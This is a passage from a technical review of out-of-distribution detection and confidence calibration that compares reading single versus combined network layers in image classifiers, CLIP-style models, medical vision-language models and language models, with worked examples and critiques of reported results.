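The Brier score, the squared difference between the probabilities and the correct labels, improved less. With temperature scaling, it fell from 0.3865 to 0.3842 for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, and from 0.6784 to 0.6554 for VGG16 on CIFAR-100. For DenseNet121 on CIFAR-100, it stayed at 0.6261.

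### Effect on unseen classes

Better calibration on corrupted images improved detection only slightly. Tomani and colleagues tested how well the top probability of a DenseNet169 trained on ImageNet detected photographs from 200 classes that ImageNet lacks. Adding the hidden layers to temperature scaling raised AUROC from 84.92% to 85.50%. With the other four calibration methods, the gains ranged from 0.68 to 2.19 points.

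The published FPR95 values are less trustworthy. For one method, IRM, the reported FPR95 fell from 21.51% to 4.87% while AUROC rose to 85.81%. Those final values can't both be right. An FPR95 of 4.87% means that a threshold accepts 95% of familiar images and 4.87% of unfamiliar ones. If we pick one image of each kind at random, the familiar one scores above the threshold and the unfamiliar one below it about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.9513), so AUROC must be at least 90%.

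By comparison, replacing the norm raised AUROC by 1.75 to 3.80 points on CIFAR-10. The networks and images differ too much to rank the two methods. The methods also have different goals. Tomani and colleagues fit their weights to make the probabilities for familiar images accurate, and those weights may not be the best for detecting new classes.

### The layers that received weight

Fitting the weights is another way to choose layers without OOD data. Tomani and colleagues found that most of the weight went to a few layers, and that the logits were never among them. They conclude that calibration methods lose useful information when they use only the logits.

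However, the weights are an imperfect measure of a layer's importance. A layer whose distances vary little needs a large weight to have much effect, and two layers with similar information can share the weight between them. The logits may also get a low weight because the method already divides those same logits to compute the probabilities. Removing one layer at a time and refitting the weights would test importance more directly.

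For most tests, Tomani and colleagues read selected positions, such as the end of each residual block. When they read every layer of a CIFAR-10 ResNet18, the layer weights were spread more widely but calibration didn't necessarily improve, which they attribute to overfitting. They also report that the useful layers seem to depend on the architecture and on the model's size relative to the dataset, so one network's layer weights may not suit another.

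Calibration improved for every tested value of *k* from 1 to 200, and also when validation sets were reduced to a tenth of their size. However, the method needs more memory and computation than replacing a norm because it stores training vectors for several layers and searches them for every new image.

*Efficient Nearest Neighbor based Uncertainty Estimation for Natural Language Processing Tasks* (2024) applies the same formula to language models and criticizes the formula for ignoring the neighbours' labels. For example, an image close to many training images gets a low temperature, and therefore high confidence, even if half of those training images are cats and half are dogs.

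### Inputs far from the training data

Neither input-specific temperature prevents the extreme overconfidence that Hein and colleagues proved occurs in ReLU networks. In Yu and colleagues' replacement, the selected block's norm generally grows with the input, so the gap between the top class and the others still grows without limit.

Density-aware calibration has a similar limit. Two vectors of length one can be at most 2 apart, so the temperature can't exceed $w_0 + 2\sum_l w_l$. The logits have no upper bound, so the top probability still tends to 1. A detector could instead use the distances directly and reject any image whose features lie too far from the training data, regardless of its logits.

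## Pretrained models: reading one layer or combining several

Density-aware calibration uses several layers to set a single temperature. Detectors have also combined layers since at least 2018, and the difficulty has been deciding how much weight to give each layer.

### Early multi-layer detectors

The multi-layer version of Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis score weights its layers using logistic regression, a simple classifier trained here to separate familiar from unfamiliar examples. Training requires both kinds, so developers must supply real OOD images or make synthetic ones. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) reports that the weights vary substantially with the OOD images supplied. Shallow layers got more weight for a set of tissue images, intermediate layers for surgical images and deeper layers for ImageNet. Weights tuned on one kind of unfamiliar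 image may therefore suit only that kind.

Sastry and Oore (2020), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with Gram Matrices*, avoid this problem by using only training images. A Gram matrix records how strongly each pair of channels responds together. If one channel has activations of 1 and 2 at two positions and another has 3 and 0, the entry for the pair is 1 × 3 + 2 × 0 = 3. The detector finds the range of each entry over the training set and checks whether a new image's entries fall outside those ranges. If training images gave values between 0 and 4 for this pair, a value of 10 would be unusual.

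Using more layers doesn't guarantee better detection. *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà, 2024) tested the multi-layer Gram detector on a 32-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The detector's average AUROC on real OOD datasets was 70.4%, compared with 88.4% for the maximum softmax probability.

*Mahalanobis++* describes the single-layer Mahalanobis score, computed on the features just before the logits, as still among the most effective methods at ImageNet scale. Scaling those features to unit length consistently improved detection across 44 models.

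### One layer or all layers on clinical data

Azizmalayeri and colleagues also built a detector of their own, and they tested it with one layer and with all layers. It adds a term to an existing score when activations go beyond their usual range:

$$g(x) = \lVert \max(h - \tau, 0) \rVert_2$$

Here *h* is the vector that enters the classification layer, and τ is a threshold slightly above almost all activations on held-out familiar data. If τ is 5, activations of 3, 8 and 9 give excesses of 0, 3 and 4, so the term is √(0² + 3² + 4²) = 5.

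This term treats extreme activations as evidence that an input is unfamiliar, whereas FeatureNorm takes strong activations as a sign of familiarity. Both can be right if familiar inputs produce strong activations within a limited range.

The extra term is meant for the kind of input that Hein and colleagues' theorem covers. Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained a residual network to predict deaths in eICU, a database of US intensive-care patients. They made OOD records by multiplying one variable in a familiar record by 10, 100 or 1,000. As the factor grew, the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability fell from 47.9% to 30.6% and then 13.2%, so the network was usually more confident on the most extreme records than on familiar ones. With the extra term, AUROC rose from 69.5% to 87.3% and then 93.6%.

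In a separate test, they computed the term at every hidden layer, divided it by the number of units in that layer and added up the results. Every detection method did better with the last hidden layer alone on eICU, but many did better with all layers on a dataset of measurements from diabetic eye examinations. The last hidden layer alone was better on average across the two datasets.

The experiment doesn't show why the results differ between the datasets. It used 54,826 patients from eICU and only 1,151 examinations from the eye dataset, but the variables and prediction tasks differ too. It also tested only records with one variable multiplied by 1,000. A range check on each variable would catch many of those, so the result is weak evidence about detecting subtler changes.

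### Seven pretrained models, one score at every layer

Developers increasingly start from a pretrained model, a network that someone else has already trained on a large general dataset. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues examined seven families of such models:

- CLIP learned to match images with their captions.
- SigLIP 2 and the Perception Encoder are newer models that also learned from images and text.
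- DINOv2 and MoCo v3 learned from images without labels.
- MAE learned to reconstruct hidden parts of images.
- Supervised vision transformers learned from class labels.

CLIP can classify images into classes that nobody trained it on. A developer writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP turns the image and each prompt into vectors. The detection score, called maximum concept matching (MCM), applies softmax to the similarities between the image vector *I* and the prompt vectors $T_k$:

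$$S(x) = \max_j \frac{e^{\cos(I(x),\,T_j)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(I(x),\,T_k)/\tau}}$$

The score is the maximum softmax probability, computed from similarities instead of logits. For example, if the similarities to three prompts are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 and the temperature τ is 1, the score is 0.356.

Meza De la Jara and colleagues computed this score at every layer of the models that match images with text, passing each layer's output through the projection that CLIP normally applies only to the final layer. For classification models, they applied the model's own classification layer to each intermediate layer's output and took the maximum softmax probability. They did no additional training. The familiar images came from ImageNet, and the unfamiliar ones came from iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN and Places (both scenes), and Textures.

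Most models detected unfamiliar images best at the final layer. In CLIP ViT-B/16, a 12-layer transformer, AUROC rose steadily with depth. The exceptions, such as a lower FPR95 at layer 3 of DINOv2, were infrequent and depended on the model. Guglielmo and Masana had found that the best hidden layers often beat the logits, but they chose those layers using the OOD test images and didn't pass the activations through the final classification layer.

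### When averaging layers helps

The same models gave a different picture when Meza De la Jara and colleagues averaged the scores of several layers, always including the final one:

$$\bar S(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{l \in \mathcal{L}} S_l(x)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of layers. Combining layers improved CLIP models most consistently, and combinations of three to six layers worked best. MoCo v3 and MAE improved moderately, SigLIP 2 and DINOv2 less reliably, and supervised transformers hardly at all. In the larger CLIP ViT-L/14 and in the Perception Encoder, combining many layers raised FPR95.

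Averaging two layers' scores helps when the layers separate the images about equally well but make different errors. Suppose each layer's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and familiar images score 1 higher on average than unfamiliar ones. Each layer alone has an AUROC of 76%. If their errors are independent, averaging reduces the standard deviation to 0.71 and raises AUROC to 84%. If the layers always give identical scores, AUROC stays at 76%. If the errors are independent but the second layer gives familiar and unfamiliar images the same average score, averaging halves the gap and AUROC falls to 69%.

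Meza De la Jara and colleagues compared activation patterns between layers and found that similarity fell faster in CLIP than in supervised models as the layers got farther apart. Distant layers in CLIP are therefore more likely to make different errors. CLIP's layers also often predicted the same class, especially in the smaller transformers, while in supervised models the agreement was mainly between nearby layers.

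Their appendix offers a proof that averaging also makes the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images wider than any single layer's. This can't be right, because the gap after averaging is just the average of the layers' gaps. If two layers have gaps of 0.3 and 0.1, the combined gap is 0.2, which is smaller than 0.3. Any benefit of a plain average must come from reducing the spread of the scores.

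### Confidence that rises near the end

Meza De la Jara and colleagues also plotted the entropy of the predicted class probabilities at each layer. With 1,000 classes, entropy is 6.9 when all classes are equally likely and 0 when one class has all the probability. In supervised models, entropy was close to its maximum in early layers and dropped sharply near the final layers. CLIP's entropy changed more gradually with depth, and SigLIP 2's remained high throughout. The paper's text groups MAE with the supervised models, but the plot's caption groups it with CLIP as a model whose entropy varies more across depth.

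The curves show why averaging helped supervised models so little. A layer that gives every image a top probability of about 0.001 adds nearly the same amount to every score, so the final layer still determines the ranking.

The entropy curves are weaker evidence of overconfidence. Entropy measures a prediction's certainty but not its accuracy, so a network that becomes both certain and accurate in its final layers produces the same drop. Entropy also depends on the scale of the scores. CLIP's similarities lie between −1 and 1, so with 1,000 classes and a temperature of 1, its top probability can't exceed about 0.7%. At that temperature, even a perfect match has high entropy, whereas a supervised model's logits have no such limit. The shape of each curve is therefore more informative than comparing entropy levels between models.

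### Choosing a combination by entropy

Since the best combination varies between models, Meza De la Jara and colleagues propose a rule for choosing one without OOD data. For each candidate combination, the rule computes the average score of many unlabelled familiar images. It sorts those scores into a histogram and calculates the histogram's entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{b=1}^{B} p_b \log p_b$$

Here $p_b$ is the share of images in bin *b*. The entropy is 1.39 if 100 scores are spread evenly over four bins, and 0 if they all fall into one. The rule picks the combination with the lowest entropy, on the theory that unfamiliar images are easier to separate when the scores of familiar images are concentrated.

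This entropy measures how much the scores vary between images, while the entropy in the previous curves measures how uncertain the network is about the class of each image. A 12-layer encoder has 562 possible combinations of at most five layers that include the final one. Choosing among them took about 50 seconds on one graphics card.

The table gives FPR95 for four CLIP image encoders, with ImageNet as the familiar data. RN50x4 is a ResNet, and the others are transformers.

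| Encoder | Layers read | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Final | 30.67% | 37.41% | 43.67% | 57.34% | 42.27% |
| ViT-B/16 | Combination | 15.98% | 45.58% | 35.71% | 25.51% | 30.70% |
| ViT-B/32 | Final | 33.85% | 40.99% | 46.71% | 60.90% | 45.61% |
| ViT-B/32 | Combination | 12.02% | 28.98% | 35.69% | 39.36% | 29.01% |
| RN50x4 | Final | 44.00% | 35.13% | 44.30% | 57.22% | 45.16% |
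| RN50x4 | Combination | 41.79% | 31.83% | 40.46% | 52.38% | 41.61% |
| ViT-L/14 | Final | 24.91% | 29.58% | 35.51% | 58.65% | 37.16% |
| ViT-L/14 | Combination | 25.15% | 29.21% | 35.02% | 58.99% | 37.09% |

The average fell by 11.57 points with ViT-B/16 and by 16.60 with ViT-B/32, but by only 0.07 with the larger ViT-L/14. With ViT-B/16, SUN worsened by about eight points while Places improved by about eight, although both contain scenes. In Meza De la Jara and colleagues' own results, Textures or iNaturalist improved most with three of the four encoders. This contradicts their claim that the largest reductions occur on SUN and Places, because early layers retain layout and background. With ViT-L/14, all the changes were below half a point.

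The rule also improved detection of near-OOD images. On two datasets that closely resemble ImageNet, it raised average AUROC from 68.12% to 75.71% and lowered FPR95 from 85.08% to 74.77%, which means the detector still accepted about three quarters of the unfamiliar images.

Results on a second familiar dataset, Pascal-VOC, were less even. The average FPR95 over six OOD datasets fell from 40.20% to 26.97% with ViT-B/16 but only from 44.80% to 43.77% with ViT-B/32, where the combination raised FPR95 on Places from 37.70% to 49.17%. Despite the paper's claim of the best average on both familiar datasets, a method that modifies the model's weights and uses local image features did slightly better on Pascal-VOC, at 26.74%.

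The benefit of combining layers also depended on the score. With ViT-B/16, combining layers lowered the average FPR95 of the maximum similarity without softmax from 67.72% to 59.12%, but it lowered that of the energy score only from 98.72% to 98.09%, which is still close to useless. The energy score's AUROC at the final layer was 36.17%, so unfamiliar images tended to score as more familiar than ImageNet images, and averaging layers did not correct this.

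### What the shared projection can hide

Meza De la Jara and colleagues read intermediate layers through CLIP's projection, which was trained on the final layer's output, and their weak results at single layers depend on that choice. A direction that has a particular meaning in the final layer's output may mean something else, or nothing, at layer 6. A poor score therefore shows that the projection doesn't suit the layer, which may still contain useful information.

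Suppose a projection keeps only the first of two features. A familiar image has features (1, 5), and an unfamiliar one has (1, −5). Both project to 1, so MCM can't separate them, but a nearest-neighbour score on the original features easily would.

The problem is worse for the ResNet, RN50x4. Its intermediate layers have different numbers of channels, so Meza De la Jara and colleagues use a random projection to make the features the same size. The projection roughly preserves the distances between images but doesn't align the features with the prompts, so the intermediate scores may have little to do with the classes the prompts describe.

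Other evidence suggests that intermediate layers probably do contain useful information. Bolya and colleagues (2025) reported that the best visual embeddings in their Perception Encoder are not at the network's output. Yet under the shared projection, detection with that model improved steadily up to the final layer. Anthony and Kamnitsas fitted a separate Mahalanobis score to each layer in their chest X-ray experiments, and earlier layers beat the last hidden layer by a wide margin. Fitting a separate score to each layer of CLIP, using only familiar images, would show how much of the final layer's advantage comes from the projection.

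### What low entropy can hide

The selection rule has a more basic weakness, because it never compares familiar images with anything else. A combination that gives every image the same score has an entropy of 0, the lowest possible value, but an AUROC of 50%. Conversely, if familiar images have scores spread evenly between 0.6 and 1 and every unfamiliar image scores below 0.5, the entropy is high even though the scores separate the two groups perfectly.

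Outliers can also make the rule give misleading results. Suppose the histogram runs from the lowest to the highest score, and 100 images are spread evenly over its four bins. If one more image scores far above the rest, the bins must widen to include it. The other 100 images may then all fall into the lowest bin, which cuts the entropy from 1.39 to about 0.06. The detector can still recognise those 100 images as well as before, because their scores haven't changed.

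The rule nonetheless worked on average for CLIP. Meza De la Jara and colleagues plotted entropy against FPR95 for many combinations and found that those with low entropy tended to have low FPR95, particularly when they had few layers. Every combination includes the final layer, which detects reasonably well on its own, so the rule can't choose only uninformative layers.

The entropy rule's own contribution is less clear. Choosing layers at random gave similar results on average, though individual choices varied widely. Much of the average gain therefore seems to come simply from combining layers, and the rule's main benefit may be avoiding bad combinations. Summing FeatureNorm over several blocks had also helped one network and harmed another, so combining layers can make detection worse.

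The best combinations also depended on the familiar dataset. Meza De la Jara and colleagues used OOD data to find the 50 best combinations for ImageNet and the 50 best for Pascal-VOC, and only four appeared in both lists. But those four had an average FPR95 of 30.0%, compared with 28.8% when the entropy rule chose separately for each dataset. One combination could therefore have served both datasets with only a slightly higher FPR95, if someone could identify it without OOD data.

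### Medical images

Medical images are a harder test of the entropy rule. In *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation*, Rai, Di Salvo and colleagues applied it to UniMedCLIP and BioMedCLIP, two models trained on medical images and text. The two familiar datasets were MIDOG, which contains tissue samples showing dividing and non-dividing cells, and OASIS, which contains brain MRI scans.

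When Rai and colleagues tested single layers of UniMedCLIP, the best layer depended on the type of image. Early layers were best at detecting unfamiliar tissue images, while later ones, which they call "deeper" in one place and "mid-level" in another, worked better for brain scans. The final layer was not the best for either. Rai and colleagues attribute the difference to fine texture in tissue samples and larger anatomical patterns in brain scans. But the two datasets also differ in their prompts and OOD images, so the comparison doesn't isolate texture as the cause.

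They also found that the entropy rule was unstable. The familiar brain dataset had fewer than 1,000 images, so changing the number of histogram bins could change which layers the rule selected. Across bin counts of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, AUROC varied by up to 19.3 points. Their solution is to calculate entropy with all five bin counts and choose the combination with the lowest average:

$$\bar H = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H_k$$

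Here $H_k$ is the entropy with the *k*-th bin count, and *K* is 5. Suppose one combination has entropies of 0.8 and 2.0 at two bin counts, and another has 1.1 and 1.5. The first looks better with the coarse histogram, but the second has the lower average.

The table compares this estimate with a single 16-bin histogram and with the final layer alone. Each cell gives AUROC, then FPR95, in per cent.

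| Model | Familiar data | OOD type | Final layer | Single histogram | Several bin counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniMedCLIP | Tissue | Near | 50.5 / 94.5 | 29.1 / 99.7 | 54.6 / 94.4 |
| UniMedCLIP | Tissue | Far | 84.3 / 49.3 | 97.1 / 16.6 | 97.4 / 13.4 |
| UniMedCLIP | Brain MRI | Near | 55.2 / 99.9 | 100.0 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 0.0 |
| UniMedCLIP | Brain MRI | Far | 8.6 / 100.0 | 97.7 / 6.5 | 99.2 / 1.0 |
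| BioMedCLIP | Tissue | Near | 52.7 / 95.6 | 32.1 / 97.3 | 36.4 / 100.0 |
| BioMedCLIP | Tissue | Far | 46.3 / 99.1 | 99.8 / 1.3 | 99.5 / 2.7 |
| BioMedCLIP | Brain MRI | Near | 90.4 / 34.8 | 50.0 / 78.5 | 97.3 / 14.3 |
| BioMedCLIP | Brain MRI | Far | 49.0 / 99.9 | 60.7 / 39.3 | 100.0 / 0.0 |

Combining layers using several bin counts beat the final layer in all four tests on brain scans and both tests on far-OOD tissue images, mostly by a wide margin. Using a single histogram also beat the final layer in five of those six tests, but in the sixth, on near-OOD brain scans with BioMedCLIP, it lowered AUROC from 90.4% to 50.0%. On near-OOD tissue images, the single histogram lowered AUROC to about 30% with both models, well below chance. Using several bin counts raised UniMedCLIP to 54.6%, barely above chance, but BioMedCLIP only to 36.4%. These results are direct evidence that low entropy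 on familiar images doesn't ensure separation. Averaging over bin counts makes the entropy estimate more stable, but a score that is the same for every image still has zero entropy at every bin count.

The near-OOD tissue images come from other cancer types, species and imaging set-ups. Many may still show dividing and non-dividing cells, so they could count as in-distribution under Zhang and colleagues' definition. The near-OOD brain images are CT scans, which look very different from the in-distribution MRI scans. This may be why detection reached 100%.

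The small number of prompts may also explain some of the final layer's failures. Rai and colleagues used four prompts for brain scans and nine for tissue. Softmax ignores the overall level of the similarities, as it does with logits, so an image that matches every prompt poorly can still get a high score. On far-OOD images with UniMedCLIP, the final layer's AUROC was 8.6%. Reversing its ranking would have given 91.4%, so the layer held usable information even though the score ranked the images in the wrong order.

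### Language models

Researchers have also combined layers to detect out-of-distribution text. In *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022) combined the hidden layers of transformer classifiers, then scored each text by how central it was among the training examples. In *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection*, Darrin, Staerman and colleagues (2023) instead computed existing scores at every layer and combined the results. They argue that relying on the last layer is arbitrary.

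Recent work has moved from classifiers to large language models. *Conversational Context Classification* (2026) trains one-class support vector machines (SVMs) on the hidden states of these models and compares layers. Abdelzad and colleagues had previously used one-class SVMs on early layers of image networks.

Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, instead use the changes between layers to detect requests outside the domain that a developer built an application for. They use sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Their detectors learn how these features change from layer to layer on text from the intended domain. EOOD also compares neighbouring layers, but it selects one block and reduces the change there to one number. Shaheen and Mendelson report that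 their method distinguishes out-of-domain text well in Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

More evidence about depth comes from work on hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Detecting them is a different task from OOD detection, because a model can answer a familiar type of question wrongly or an unfamiliar one correctly.

*DRIFT* (2026) tested hallucination detectors at every layer of Qwen2.5-7B. Detection worked best at intermediate to late layers and declined near the end. *DRIFT* attributes the decline to the final layers discarding information the model doesn't need to predict the next word. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) found the peak earlier, at about layers 8 to 14, and suggests that the final layers become overconfident. Adding up all layers' scores made detection much worse, because the first and last layers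 separated true from false answers poorly.

*Grad Detect* (2026) found a much smaller effect of depth. Its method detects hallucinations from gradients, which measure how a small change in a model's weights would affect its output. Across eleven models, using only the last five layers gave 98–99% of the accuracy of using all layers, and using only the first five gave 96–97%. Combining layers from different parts of the network gave small but consistent gains. But computing the gradient at an early layer requires working backwards through every later layer, so a good result from early gradients doesn't show that the early activations alone contain the same information.

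### Confidence across the layers of a language model

The closest parallel to an overconfident last block is in *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which measured the calibration of eight families of language models on multiple-choice questions in more than 100 languages. On one benchmark, LLaMA3 had an average calibration error of 4.6% in English and 23.1% in the other 14 languages.

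To find out where the error arises, they attached the model's output layer to each intermediate layer. The final layer still chose the answer $\hat y$, and layer *l* supplied only the confidence in it:

$$\text{Conf}_l(x) = \big[\text{softmax}(W h_l)\big]_{\hat y}$$

Here $h_l$ is the hidden state at layer *l*, and *W* is the weight matrix of the output layer. If the final layer's answer has a probability of 0.9 at that layer and 0.5 at layer 26, the model keeps the answer but reports a confidence of 0.5.

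In English, calibration improved with depth and was best at the final layer. In most other languages it was best somewhat earlier, at layer 24 of 32 in LLaMA3 and layer 26 of 32 in Aya. The same pattern appeared in all eight families and in a LLaMA model with 70 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training mostly on English adapts the final layer to English at the expense of other languages.

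At the final layer, Aya was overconfident in every language, but LLaMA3 was underconfident outside English, so lowering confidence would have helped Aya and made LLaMA3 worse. The English results also show that confidence can become more accurate as it rises towards the end of a network. This is another reason not to treat the falling entropy of supervised image models as proof of overconfidence.

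Zhou and colleagues compared layers by calibration error and did not test whether any layer could detect unfamiliar questions. An earlier layer with better calibration is not necessarily better at detecting them, because well-calibrated probabilities can still rank inputs badly, as they can in image classifiers. Zhou's method for choosing a layer also needs validation questions with known answers, whereas the entropy rule for CLIP needs only unlabelled images.

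Training can change the final layers' confidence directly. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained a language model to state how confident it is in its answers. Calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 0.345 to 0.358. On average, the model's stated confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.523 before training and by 0.045 afterwards. The experimenters also applied the output layer to intermediate states and found that training had made the confidence signal in the late layers clearer. As with T2FNorm in image classifiers, the late layers' behaviour depended on the training objective as well as their position in the network.
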